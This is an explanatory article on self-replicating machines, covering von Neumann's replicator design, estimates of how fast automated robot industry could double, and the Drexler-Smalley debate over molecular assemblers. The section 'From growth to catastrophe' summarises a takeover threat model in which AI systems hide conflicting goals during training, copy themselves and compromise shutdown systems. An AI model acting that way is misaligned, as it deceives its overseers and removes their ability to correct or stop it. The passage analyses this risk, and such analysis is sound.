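# Self-replicating robot factories, machine swarms and the idea of a single distributed mind

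## What self-replicating factories, swarms and distributed agents are

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that makes a working copy of itself, which can then make further copies. Engineers and mathematicians have studied the idea since the 1940s. Space planners took it up as a cheap way to industrialise the Moon, since a factory that builds more factories out of local rock saves the cost of launching them. The idea also appears in a catastrophic-risk scenario in which robots run mines, refineries and workshops that produce more robots and more of these facilities. The machines work in groups too large for people to steer each machine, so they coordinate among themselves. AI systems, many of them instances of the same trained model, direct the work. At some point the whole collection acts as a single agent with aims that nobody gave it, and people cannot stop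 it.

The scenario requires three claims to be true: that machine industry can copy itself quickly, that people lose the ability to direct it, and that the machines act together as one agent. None of these implies another. A lunar factory could double every year and still shut down on command. A few hundred drones could escape their operators' control without building any new ones. An AI system running as thousands of instances in rented data centres could pursue one plan with no robots at all. The full scenario is therefore at most as likely as its least likely claim, but some danger can remain even if one of the claims is false. Fast-replicating machines with no human direction and no shared plan would resemble an invasive weed more than a rival, but they would still be a serious problem.

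### Swarms, copies and agents

A swarm is many machines that coordinate mainly by local sensing and messages, with nobody steering each one separately. Each drone in a swarm might keep a set distance from its nearest neighbours and match their heading, and these rules produce the flock's shape. A thousand robot arms following one central timetable are not a swarm in this sense. The members of a swarm may all run the same program or different ones, as when scouts find material and carriers of another design fetch it.

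For AI systems, "copy" means specifically a running instance that shares its trained weights with other instances. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the system responds to an input. Two copies given identical inputs respond alike, apart from any randomness built into the system, but their inputs are seldom identical. One may be running a furnace while the other routes trucks, each with its own instructions and its own record of events. Information in one copy's record reaches the other only through a message.

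An agent is something that has goals and beliefs and chooses its actions based on them. A group agent is a collective that has goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them consistently enough for others to treat it as one agent. A company is an example, since it can keep to a contract that most of its employees have never read. A flock of starlings is probably not a group agent, even though the birds turn together. Philosophers disagree about the right test for group agency, but sharing the same weights is not enough to make AI systems a single agent, because two copies of one system can play chess against each other.

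In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a system probably needs parts with considerable autonomy to survive frequent faults (*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, edited by Arthur Burks and published posthumously in 1966). Such parts could reorganise themselves and take control in an emergency, but they could also come into conflict with one another. Von Neumann was conjecturing about the human nervous system, but the same trade-off applies to machines spread across many sites.

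### Von Neumann's replicator

Those lectures also contain the standard account of how a machine could copy itself. Living things can reproduce without becoming simpler each generation, and von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could do the same. He had reason to expect complexity to fall, because a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the other plus rules for constructing it.

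He imagined a machine floating in a container among a practically unlimited supply of loose parts. A 1948 version had eight kinds of part: four that handled signals, a rigid girder, an organ that welds, an organ that cuts and a "muscle" that contracts. The machine catches whatever part drifts against it and tests it to find out what it is. A girder carries no signal, for example, and a muscle shortens when stimulated. In Freitas and Merkle's account in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the machine throws back any part its instructions do not call for and tries another.

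The machine has three working units and a set of instructions. The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, takes a description and makes two copies of it. The controller, C, switches on A and B in the right order. The instructions describe A, B and C. They are encoded in a chain of girders, where a side girder stands for a one and a missing side girder for a zero.

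1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one set of instructions into two.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one set as a program and builds a new A, B and C, destroying that set in the process.
3. The controller fastens the remaining set to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

Von Neumann solved the puzzle by using the instructions twice, once as a program and once as data to copy. If the instructions had to include a complete description of themselves, that description would need another inside it, and so on without end. Von Neumann's instructions describe only the three working units. The copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, as a photocopier duplicates a page in any language, so longer instructions don't require a more complex copier. Living cells turned out to do much the same. Freitas and Merkle compare the constructor to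 ribosomes, which build proteins according to genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, but they warn that the match is not complete.

Burks points out that the procedure above leaves the parent with no instructions. Only the offspring can reproduce again, so ten rounds yield eleven machines, of which one can still reproduce. If the copier makes three sets of instructions instead of two, the parent keeps one and both machines can reproduce again, so ten rounds yield 1,024 machines that can all reproduce. The definition of self-replication therefore has to include the ability to copy again.

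In this design, the constructor, copier and controller can reproduce only in combination. The instructions may also describe an extra device D, and the offspring then comes with D attached. Because D can be anything the available parts allow, the replicator is a general manufacturing plant as well as a machine that copies itself.

Von Neumann proved that a self-copying machine is logically possible, but his proof doesn't show how much one would cost or how fast it would work. He assumed a supply of finished parts and set aside fuel and energy, intending to return to them later. Taylor and Dorin observe in *From Idea to Reality* that the design also has no means of self-repair. Nobody built the machine or even designed it in full. Estimates of its size in Freitas and Merkle's survey range from 32,000 parts to millions.

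Software is much easier to replicate than machinery. A self-replicating program needs little more than a copying mechanism, because someone else has already built the computer that will run the new copy. This largely explains why self-copying programs have been common for decades while self-copying machinery has not. It also means that software cannot outgrow the supply of computers unless something makes more of them.

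### Why the usual proposal is a factory

Self-assembly joins ready-made parts into a structure without making new parts. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made wooden blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting pattern when someone shook the surface under them. *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems* (Bray and Groß, 2023) reviews the research field of robots that dock with one another to form larger bodies. In both cases the number of assembled structures can grow, but the number of blocks or robots stays the same until a conventional workshop makes more.

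A highly automated car plant makes many cars but never builds another car plant. A plant where robot arms assemble more robot arms comes closer to self-replication, but as long as outside suppliers provide the motors, bearings and chips, and a construction firm puts up the next building, the wider economy is doing most of the replication.

Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, call a machine autotrophic if it copies itself from raw materials without assistance, and assisted if it needs people or other machines for some of the steps. The boundary depends on what the surroundings provide and what counts as a raw material. For a circuit board, that could be an etched board, a plain copper-clad board, or some copper, glass and epoxy resin, and they leave the choice to what a reasonable person would say. Nearly all living species are assisted, since they depend on other species. So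 a machine can multiply without being self-sufficient, though people can more easily stop one that depends on them.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a 1980 study group, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, considers two routes for a lunar factory. In "unit replication", one self-contained unit makes another identical to itself. In "unit growth", as Freitas and Merkle describe it, a population of specialist devices does the work together. The case for unit growth is that most tools do one job. A lathe cuts around an axis, so it can help make a shaft but not a circuit board. A lone robot that copied itself from rock would have to contain the equivalent of a mine, a smelter, a machine shop and an electronics plant. A well-equipped industrial site can spread those jobs over many machines, none of which can reproduce alone, and von Neumann's proof shows that this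 is logically possible. Even in the group's unit-replication design, the unit was a whole factory.

Closure is the share of a replicating system's parts, materials, energy and information that the system supplies itself. To test for it, Freitas and Merkle ask whether the system's output equals or exceeds what its structure requires. Answering that for a real factory takes a large calculation.

A vitamin part is a component, such as a microchip, that a replicating system cannot make and must get from outside. The RepRap is a desktop 3D printer that prints many of its own parts. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) lists its vitamin parts as motors, solenoids, conductive cable, a heating element and some of the electronics.

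Since von Neumann, more self-replicating machines have been designed than built. Nils Aall Barricelli ran self-reproducing patterns of numbers on a Princeton computer in 1953. Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, began an automatic assembly machine as a first step towards a self-reproducing system but abandoned it in 1974, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments*. Freitas (1981) proposed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed, the smallest set of machines that could start a replicating industry. In 1998 a conference offered $1,000 for a working self-replicating machine in any physical medium and received no entries. The RepRap printer reached about 4,500 machines in two and a half years, by Jones and colleagues' estimate, but people supplied the missing parts and assembled each one. Jones and colleagues also reported that nobody had yet made an autotrophic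 machine. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) returned to the lunar plan, proposing a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before it started to replicate.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If every machine or factory in a population builds one copy of itself in a fixed period, called the doubling time, the population doubles each period. Ten doublings multiply the starting number by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by 1,048,576. A population that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t, provided nothing wears out or runs short.

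An ordinary factory's total output grows linearly, because it makes the same number of products each year and those products do not make more. Suppose a conventional plant makes 1,000 robots a year, while a single robot starts a population that doubles every year. After ten years the plant has made 10,000 robots and the doubling population has 1,024. It is still behind after thirteen years, with 8,192 robots to the plant's 13,000, but a year later it leads by 16,384 to 14,000. After twenty years it has more than a million robots, and the plant has made 20,000. Someone who watched only the first decade would have had little reason to worry about the doubling population.

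The size of the population after ten years depends heavily on the doubling time. A doubling time of two years multiplies the population by 32, one year by 1,024, and six months by 1,048,576. Vitamin parts, which the factory has to import, can make growth linear instead of exponential. If each new robot needs an imported chip and the supplier ships enough for 1,000 robots a year, the population grows by at most 1,000 a year, however quickly the factory makes everything else.

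Doubling also ends when supplies run out. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) describes how bacteria usually grow in a flask of fresh medium. After a lag while the cells adjust, they grow exponentially, then plateau once they have used up the nutrients. Experimenters can keep exponential growth going for many generations only by repeatedly diluting the culture with fresh medium. To keep doubling, a machine population would need a comparable supply of ore, energy, building sites and imported parts. In one lunar plan that Freitas and Merkle describe, a single unit multiplies into many hundreds, and they warn that the expansion needs careful planning to avoid running out of space and materials. How far machine industry could grow depends on how many doublings it can complete before one of those supplies runs out, and how long each doubling takes.

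## The argument that robot industry could double every year or faster

Two works argue that a fully automated industry could double in size about once a year with present-day machinery, and later in weeks or days. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the longer case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a shorter case with similar numbers. Both works start from an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

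Factories have long used machines to make machines without any such explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute this to the need for human labour. Someone has to run and repair each machine, so adding machines without adding workers brings less and less extra output. If AI systems and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled workers, that limit would disappear, and industry could keep reinvesting its output in its own growth.

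Even so, both pairs of authors expect industry to take off later than software. A new AI system can run as millions of copies as soon as its training ends, but Davidson and Hadshar think millions of robots would take years to build even after someone had perfected the design.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages, and people do the physical work in the first. Workers wear phones or other sensors, AI systems watch them and advise them in real time, and managers (by now also AI systems) use the data to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors, which gives twelve, and rounding to about ten. Better direction might double the output of a typical worker, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation might triple the output of a typical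 firm, since top firms are about three times as productive as the mean. The manual workforce might also double, as AI takes over office work and people move to physical jobs.

The factors probably overlap. A top firm may owe part of its lead to better workers or newer equipment, and advice from an AI system doesn't supply new equipment. Doubling the manual workforce requires as many new manual workers as there are now, and without that factor the gain is sixfold. Any such gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

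Robots then take over more and more of the physical work until they do all of it, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that any single robot could copy itself, and expect "unit growth" of the kind considered in the 1980 lunar study, spread over many factories. Humanoid robots would be common at first because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but specialised machines would gradually replace them.

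In the last stage, designers move to smaller and smaller machines because small things are faster to build. The claim about speed is a claim about physics and needs to be examined separately.

### A doubling time from US factory accounts

To estimate how fast robot factories could double at first, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's machinery plus unlimited cheap AI to control it. The method they trust more compares the value of a factory with the value it adds each year. If a billion-dollar factory adds a billion dollars of value a year, all in the form of new factory equipment, it produces its own equivalent in a year. If it adds half a billion, it needs two years:

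doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

Their summary table inverts this fraction, though their worked examples use it correctly. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give 5.4 for capital and 2.6 for value added, so the doubling time is 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years. This calculation treats new equipment as idle until the whole stock has doubled. If every new machine starts making others immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48% a year, and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.4 years.

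They also give both amounts in billions of dollars instead of trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross Domestic Product*, puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2.67 trillion. A capital stock of $5.4 billion is impossible, because the bureau's *Private fixed investment* shows that manufacturers spent $124 billion on buildings alone that year. A stock of $5.4 trillion is plausible. It would be 16% of all private nonresidential capital, which the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts at $33.7 trillion. The error doesn't affect the result, because both numbers are wrong by the same factor.

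The choice of which costs to count matters more. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they leave out labour, which they put at very roughly half of costs. According to the bureau's *Wages and salaries*, manufacturing pay in 2022 was $1.02 trillion before benefits, or 38% of value added. If the robots cost as much to run as those workers, about $1.6 trillion would remain for reinvestment, and the simple doubling time would rise from 2.1 to about 3.3 years. Davidson and Hadshar think robots would cost less than this and that running factories day and night would more than make up for the difference.

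Machines also wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses a population model to show that robots can sustain their own growth only if they make new robots faster than old ones retire. Value added is a gross figure, so wear has to be subtracted from it. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the continuous growth rate would fall from 48% to 38% and the doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 years.

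Davidson and Hadshar reduce the doubling time from two years to "roughly 1 year or less" by assuming that very capable AI management would cut it by a factor of two to four. The accounts support a doubling time of roughly two or three years but contain no evidence for this further cut, which depends on how much more a superhuman manager could get out of the same machines.

### How soon a robot would pay for itself

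The second method compares the price of a robot with the value of its labour. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot under expert AI control could do six times as much work, three times as much by working around the clock and twice that by working better. Its labour would then be worth $240,000 a year. A humanoid robot costs roughly $100,000, so it would earn back its price in five months.

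The paper then lengthens its estimate of the payback time. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because that factory will go on making robots for perhaps ten years. A robot population that doubles every year has to build a whole new set of factories every year, so the factory part of the price rises tenfold. The payback time becomes about 1.1 years if that part makes up a fifth of today's $100,000 price, about 1.6 years if it makes up half, and two years if it makes up all of it.

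Building quickly also costs more than building slowly. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would leave only weeks for construction. The paper therefore lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, then halves it, assuming that half of a robot's cost is human thinking that AI could do almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, though the paper gives this method less weight than the factory accounts.

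MacAskill and Moorhouse make nearly the same calculation. Their robot replaces a worker earning $50,000 a year, works five times the hours, costs $25,000 a year to run and pays for itself in under six months. The two payback figures are close because both calculations use the same robot price and method, so their agreement adds little evidence. Their separate example for factories gives slower growth. If an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories build other factories, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

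Both payback calculations value the robot's work at a human wage, which is reasonable for the first robots. But a hundred million robots would compete for the same jobs and push that wage down. Building and running that many would also push up the prices of land, ore and electricity. And a five-month payback doesn't mean that a robot can build another robot in five months. That depends on how many hours of robot labour and machine time go into a new robot, including the work done in the mines and power stations that supply the factory. The factory-accounts method comes closer to measuring this, but it also relies on today's prices.

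In the main text, Davidson and Hadshar give an initial doubling time "on the order of a year". In the appendix, after considering how the estimates carry over to the real world, they arrive at "a few years". They call the whole piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

### Comparison with past growth

The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, by Davidson and Hadshar's figures. They are encouraged that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. But the makers of these products could draw on a far larger economy for materials, machines and workers, which can let a new product spread quickly without any self-replication. In Zaccone and colleagues' main scenario, for example, ordinary human-run factories raise the number of humanoid robots from about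 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, an average doubling time of eighteen months.

Whole economies are a better test, because they have to produce or buy everything that growth requires. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a forum post by an engineer who builds AI systems, lists some of the highest growth rates on record. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, a rate that doubles it in 5.6 years. China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year between 2004 and 2007, a rate that doubles it in 5.2 years. Doubling every year would be more than five times as fast as either.

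The engineer nevertheless rejects the view, which the post attributes to economist Ege Erdil, that there is a limit to how fast physical capital can accumulate. Much of the price of a complex machine pays for skilled labour somewhere in its supply chain. A hospital MRI scanner, for instance, is expensive largely because its magnet needs specialised equipment that firms make in small numbers. If skilled labour became free, such machines could become much cheaper, and past growth rates would be a poor guide to future ones. This is a fair objection to treating the Korean record as an upper limit on growth. But it is still an argument about what could happen, and the engineer got the breakdown of the scanner's cost from an AI model whose exact claims the post warns against trusting.

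### Why the authors expect growth to speed up

If technology did not change, the robot population's doubling time would stay constant, but Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink because manufacturers learn as they produce. A learning curve shows how a product's cost changes with the total amount made so far. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collect, cumulative production has to double three times to halve costs in the economy as a whole, between 1 and 2.5 times in hardware industries, and up to ten times in some chemical and energy industries. They have no reliable figure for robots, so they use a range of one to five doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% with each doubling, so it halves after roughly three doublings, which is within this range.

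Davidson and Hadshar assume that when robots cost half as much to make, the population can double in half the time. The table below starts with a doubling time of one year and halves it after every three doublings.

| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Population, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3.00 | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.50 | 64 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 |
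| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.63 | 4,096 |
| 13 to 15 | 23 days | 5.81 | 32,768 |
| 16 to 18 | 11 days | 5.91 | 262,144 |

Eighteen doublings take about 5.9 years, with more than half of that time spent on the first three. The nineteenth takes less than six days. If the pattern never stopped, the population would become infinite at the six-year mark, because the successive groups of three doublings take 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years in total. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a similar rise to infinity in finite time from an economic model that combines automation with the accumulation of capital. No physical population can become infinite, so the model has to fail before that point.

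The date of the explosion depends heavily on the assumptions. If costs halve after every doubling, it comes in two years instead of six. If costs halve after every five doublings, it comes in ten years. Starting from a doubling time of two years instead of one makes all these periods twice as long.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more general argument for acceleration. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so if they also improve robot technology even slightly, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The paper gives about an 80% chance that fully automated chip production would accelerate on its own, and about 90% when AI also improves software and chip designs. It calls these numbers very rough and sets aside regulation and conflict. It also notes that new chip factories take years to build.

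The weakest step in the argument is the one from cheaper robots to faster growth. A robot can become cheaper because its parts cost less, while the factory that makes it still takes a year to build. For example, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, but the forum engineer estimates that a panel still needs about a year to generate the energy used to make it. An industry that ran only on such panels could not grow much faster than about 100% a year unless it used less energy per unit of output. The engineer considers this limit far above any predicted growth rate, but the growth implied by Forethought's later doubling times would exceed it many times over. Better panels might raise the limit, though the learning curve for prices doesn't show that they would.

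Davidson and Hadshar start with today's humanoid robots, which number fewer than 100,000, and estimate how many the Earth could power. If 5% of incoming sunlight ran robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times today's number, or about thirty doublings, and at the middle learning rate the doubling time would fall to a few hours. At their fastest learning rate it would fall to less than a second, which shows that the extrapolation has little built in to limit growth.

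But robots need factories, mines and power stations, and the world already has many of those. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people now use about 0.01% as much energy as sunlight delivers to Earth. Reaching 5% would take a 500-fold increase, which is only about nine doublings. If all of industry has to grow along with the robots and uses energy at its present efficiency, the same learning curve brings the doubling time down to about six and a half weeks by the time energy use reaches 5%. More efficient machines would allow more doublings. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they did not consider factories and infrastructure, and that any type of equipment with a poorer learning curve could hold back the rest.

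MacAskill and Moorhouse are less worried about raw materials. They calculate that supplying a hundred times today's energy from solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits total 6.6 billion. But they argue that the Earth's crust contains thousands of times as much copper at low concentrations, and that better technology could extract it or replace it.

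### Fruit flies and rats

Both works use living things to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think them too simple to rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, limbs and digestion, and in ideal conditions their populations double in days. Rats are stronger and more capable and take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

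On the table's learning curve, robots would reach the rat's pace after nine doublings and the fly's after about eighteen. Starting from 100,000 robots, nine doublings would produce a total of about 51 million robots, and eighteen would produce about 26 billion, or about three for every person now alive.

Flies and rats show that a complex object with a brain and moving limbs can copy itself quickly at ordinary temperatures. But both are assisted replicators, which start from food that other species have made. A robot industry that started from ore and sunlight would also have to make its own equivalent of that food. Duckweed is a closer match, because it grows from light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it can double its mass in under 48 hours. But duckweed only makes more duckweed, while the robots in this argument have to build every kind of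 machine in a modern economy, including computer chips. Davidson's other Forethought study adds that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that flexible computing hardware might take longer to build.

The comparison also does not set an upper limit on the speed of growth. If an animal population can double in a week, a better design might double faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that evolution cannot plan ahead, so it never selects for a short-term disadvantage that would speed up later generations. They do not claim that industry would grow as fast as flies. Industry, unlike flies, has to respect property rights and obtain planning approval. The animals are good evidence that physics permits fast self-replication, but almost no evidence about how long a network of mines, refineries and chip plants would take to reproduce.

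### From growth to catastrophe

Davidson and Hadshar see two dangers in fast growth. A country that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. AI systems that intended to overthrow humanity could also do so sooner, because many of the ways they might do it involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

The military argument depends on acceleration. Suppose two countries follow the learning curve in the table and one starts six months before the other. With a constant doubling time of one year, the leader would always have about 1.4 times as many machines. With shrinking doubling times, the leader has over 200 times as many by the time it completes its eighteenth doubling, when the follower has finished only its tenth. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the country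 leading in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.) Other countries can catch up through trade, the spread of technology, or a bottleneck that slows the leader first.

A country could also pull ahead by reinvesting more. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that authoritarian governments would do better at this, since they can hold down consumption and ignore environmental rules, and that power could shift decisively away from democracies. A nuclear war would also be more destructive if a larger world economy had built a thousand times as many warheads. All of these dangers can arise even if people remain in full control of their machines.

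*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a partial counterargument. AI progress in software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Growth that also needs chip plants, mines, construction firms and power stations involves many countries and owners, so power would be more widely spread. A decisive industrial lead therefore requires one country to bring most of that supply chain within its borders or under its influence before others respond.

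Fast growth alone would not cause an AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests and which hide this during training, then copy themselves and compromise the systems designed to shut them down. The doubling-time estimates don't make such goals more or less likely, but automated industry would change what those AI systems could do. An AI system that relies on human engineers to keep its data centres running would harm itself by disabling those engineers. It would lose that dependence once it controlled robots that could mine, build and repair, and fast growth would bring that point sooner. While AI systems still direct human workers, people can stop production by refusing to work, but they become less able to do so as robots take over the remaining physical jobs.

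## The argument for replicating machines too small to see

The industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe ends with machines that build at the scale of molecules, because small things are quicker to build than large ones. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for such machines in the popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the technical *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed assemblers, molecular-scale machines that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules under program control. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator smaller than a bacterium.

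### Why a smaller machine works faster

An arm half as long as another finishes each movement in half the time if their tips move at the same speed, because its tip has half as far to go. Designers can keep the speed the same as they shrink a machine because the stress in a moving part depends on its density and the square of its speed, but not on its size. A speed that is safe for a large arm is therefore also safe for a small arm of the same material.

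Now suppose a designer shrinks a whole machine in proportion and keeps the number of parts the same. The machine needs as many movements as before to handle its own mass, but each one is shorter:

copying time = number of movements × distance per movement ÷ tip speed

Only the distance changes, so the copying time falls in proportion to the machine's length. By this rule alone, if a one-metre machine copies itself in a year, a one-millimetre machine would take about nine hours, and a one-micrometre machine, a thousandth of a millimetre long, would take 32 seconds.

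Freitas and Merkle state the same rule in terms of mass, with copying time expected to rise as the cube root. They also plotted 126 living species and nine real or proposed machines, and found that copying time rises closer to the fourth root of mass. By that relationship, the one-millimetre machine would take about two days to copy itself instead of nine hours. The plot is a poor guide to any particular machine. For a 100-ton lunar factory, their formula gives about ten years, while its designers planned on one year. Several of the machines exist only as proposals, so most of the evidence comes from biology.

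### From one assembler to a desktop factory

Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote at length, describes a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape of instructions and moves the arm. Conveyors bring molecules, the arm presses them onto the unfinished product, and a chemical reaction bonds them. Drexler allowed a million atoms for each arm and about 100 million for a simple computer, then assumed a billion for the whole replicator to leave a wide margin. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. As long as the chemicals lasted, one replicator would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, and the population would weigh a ton in less than a day.

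An arm can make a million placements a second without moving fast if each movement is short enough. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumes a tip that moves at one centimetre a second across arcs of ten nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), which gives a million movements a second.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler shifted his focus from a single replicator to a factory the size of a desktop appliance. One arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon, so the factory needs an enormous number of them. Freitas and Merkle note that thousands of arms would fit in a cubic micrometre. Molecular machinery makes small blocks, larger machines join them into bigger ones, and after ten such stages the product is finished. Drexler's design makes a one-kilogram object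 in about an hour from a solution of small organic molecules. The factory also weighs about a kilogram, so if it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

Freitas and Merkle think the speed would make small replicators worth building when large ones are not. They estimate that a millionfold expansion would take 2 to 20 years with ordinary machine shops, and the investor would end up with an ageing and perhaps obsolete factory. At 1,000 seconds each, the twenty doublings required would take five and a half hours. (They give two and a half days, which seems to include an extra factor of ten.)

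### Where the rule breaks down

The derivation leaves out the work of making the shrunken parts. A part cannot be smaller than an atom, so a machine can shrink only so far before it has to lose parts. An assembler that starts from simple molecules also has far more pieces to place than a robot that bolts together finished motors.

Surface forces matter more as machines shrink, because a machine a thousandth as long has a thousand times as much surface for its mass. The extra surface helps it take in materials, which is one reason Forethought gives for expecting small machines to build quickly, but it also makes parts stick and rub. The physicist Richard Jones raises this problem in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines. Freitas and Merkle agree that an ordinary sliding bearing would not work in today's micrometre-scale devices, but they reply that designers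 have known about sticking since at least 1959 and have calculated how molecular parts would behave.

Jones is not satisfied with those calculations, because heat keeps every part of a molecular machine jiggling. *Nanosystems* shows that the tip of an arm can stay within an atom's width of its target. Jones accepts that a working machine needs this, but he wants simulations of fairly complex mechanisms in which the mounting jiggles too. In an interview, he predicts that scaling mechanical engineering down to atoms will be much harder than many of Drexler's followers think. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, excerpted the interview in *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*.

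Power and waste heat also limit the speed. At a constant tip speed, the mechanical power in each cubic metre of machinery rises as the machines get smaller. Heat escapes easily from a single tiny machine but not from many packed together. Freitas considers running the arms a hundred times faster, which might cut his estimate of the copying time from about 100 seconds to one. He thinks this is probably unachievable because the machines would run hotter and make more errors. A ten-nanometre force sensor that misreads 0.2% of the time at room temperature would misread 16% of the time at about 730°C.

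The machines also need a dense source of energy. By Freitas's figures, typical designs use between 100,000 and a billion watts per cubic metre, while living things use between 100 and a million. Visible sunlight at noon delivers 100 to 400 watts per square metre. That could power a layer a few millimetres thick if the machines used the least power in their range, or less than half a micrometre thick if they used the most.

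A machine's instructions do not shrink in proportion to its size, because its description has the same number of symbols at any scale and each symbol takes up at least a few atoms. In Drexler's 1986 sketch, the computer is already a hundred times as big as an arm. Drexler hoped to keep errors to one misplaced atom in a trillion. At that rate, a billion-atom replicator would copy itself without a mistake about 999 times in 1,000, but a kilogram of carbon would contain about 50 trillion misplaced atoms, so a desktop factory would have to work in spite of them.

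Fast copying is possible at small sizes, since some bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes. But the nine-hour figure for a one-millimetre machine comes only from simple geometry and is not a forecast.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, in Scientific American (2001), he argued that robots of the kind Drexler imagined would never exist. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and Smalley reasoned that an assembler would need a finger to control each atom. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into that space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger strongly enough to be lifted may not detach.

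Drexler replied in an open letter, which Baum (2003) published in *Nanotechnology* with three more letters between the two men. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. When two molecules react, the bonds to neighbouring atoms hold each atom in place.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so cannot build anything that is unstable in it. He added that no living thing makes crystals of silicon, steel or titanium. He also asked where a tiny robot would get its enzymes, and how it would detect that one had worn out.

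Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, rather than leaving them to collide at random in a liquid. Molecules that never meet cannot react, so positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. To get the right one, he argued, an arm needs a complicated group of atoms at its tip to guide both molecules, which amounts to an enzyme. He expected very few reactions to work reliably without one.

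The finger argument rules out a machine that grips every atom separately, but Drexler did not propose such a machine. He pointed to ribosomes, which show that a molecular machine can follow a program and join building blocks in the right order. Cells show that such machines can be part of a system that copies itself. But a ribosome performs essentially one reaction, in water, on about twenty kinds of building block, so it is weak evidence that a dry machine could build diamond, let alone another dry machine.

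Smalley went too far in claiming that controlled chemistry needs water. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors from hot gases. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim.

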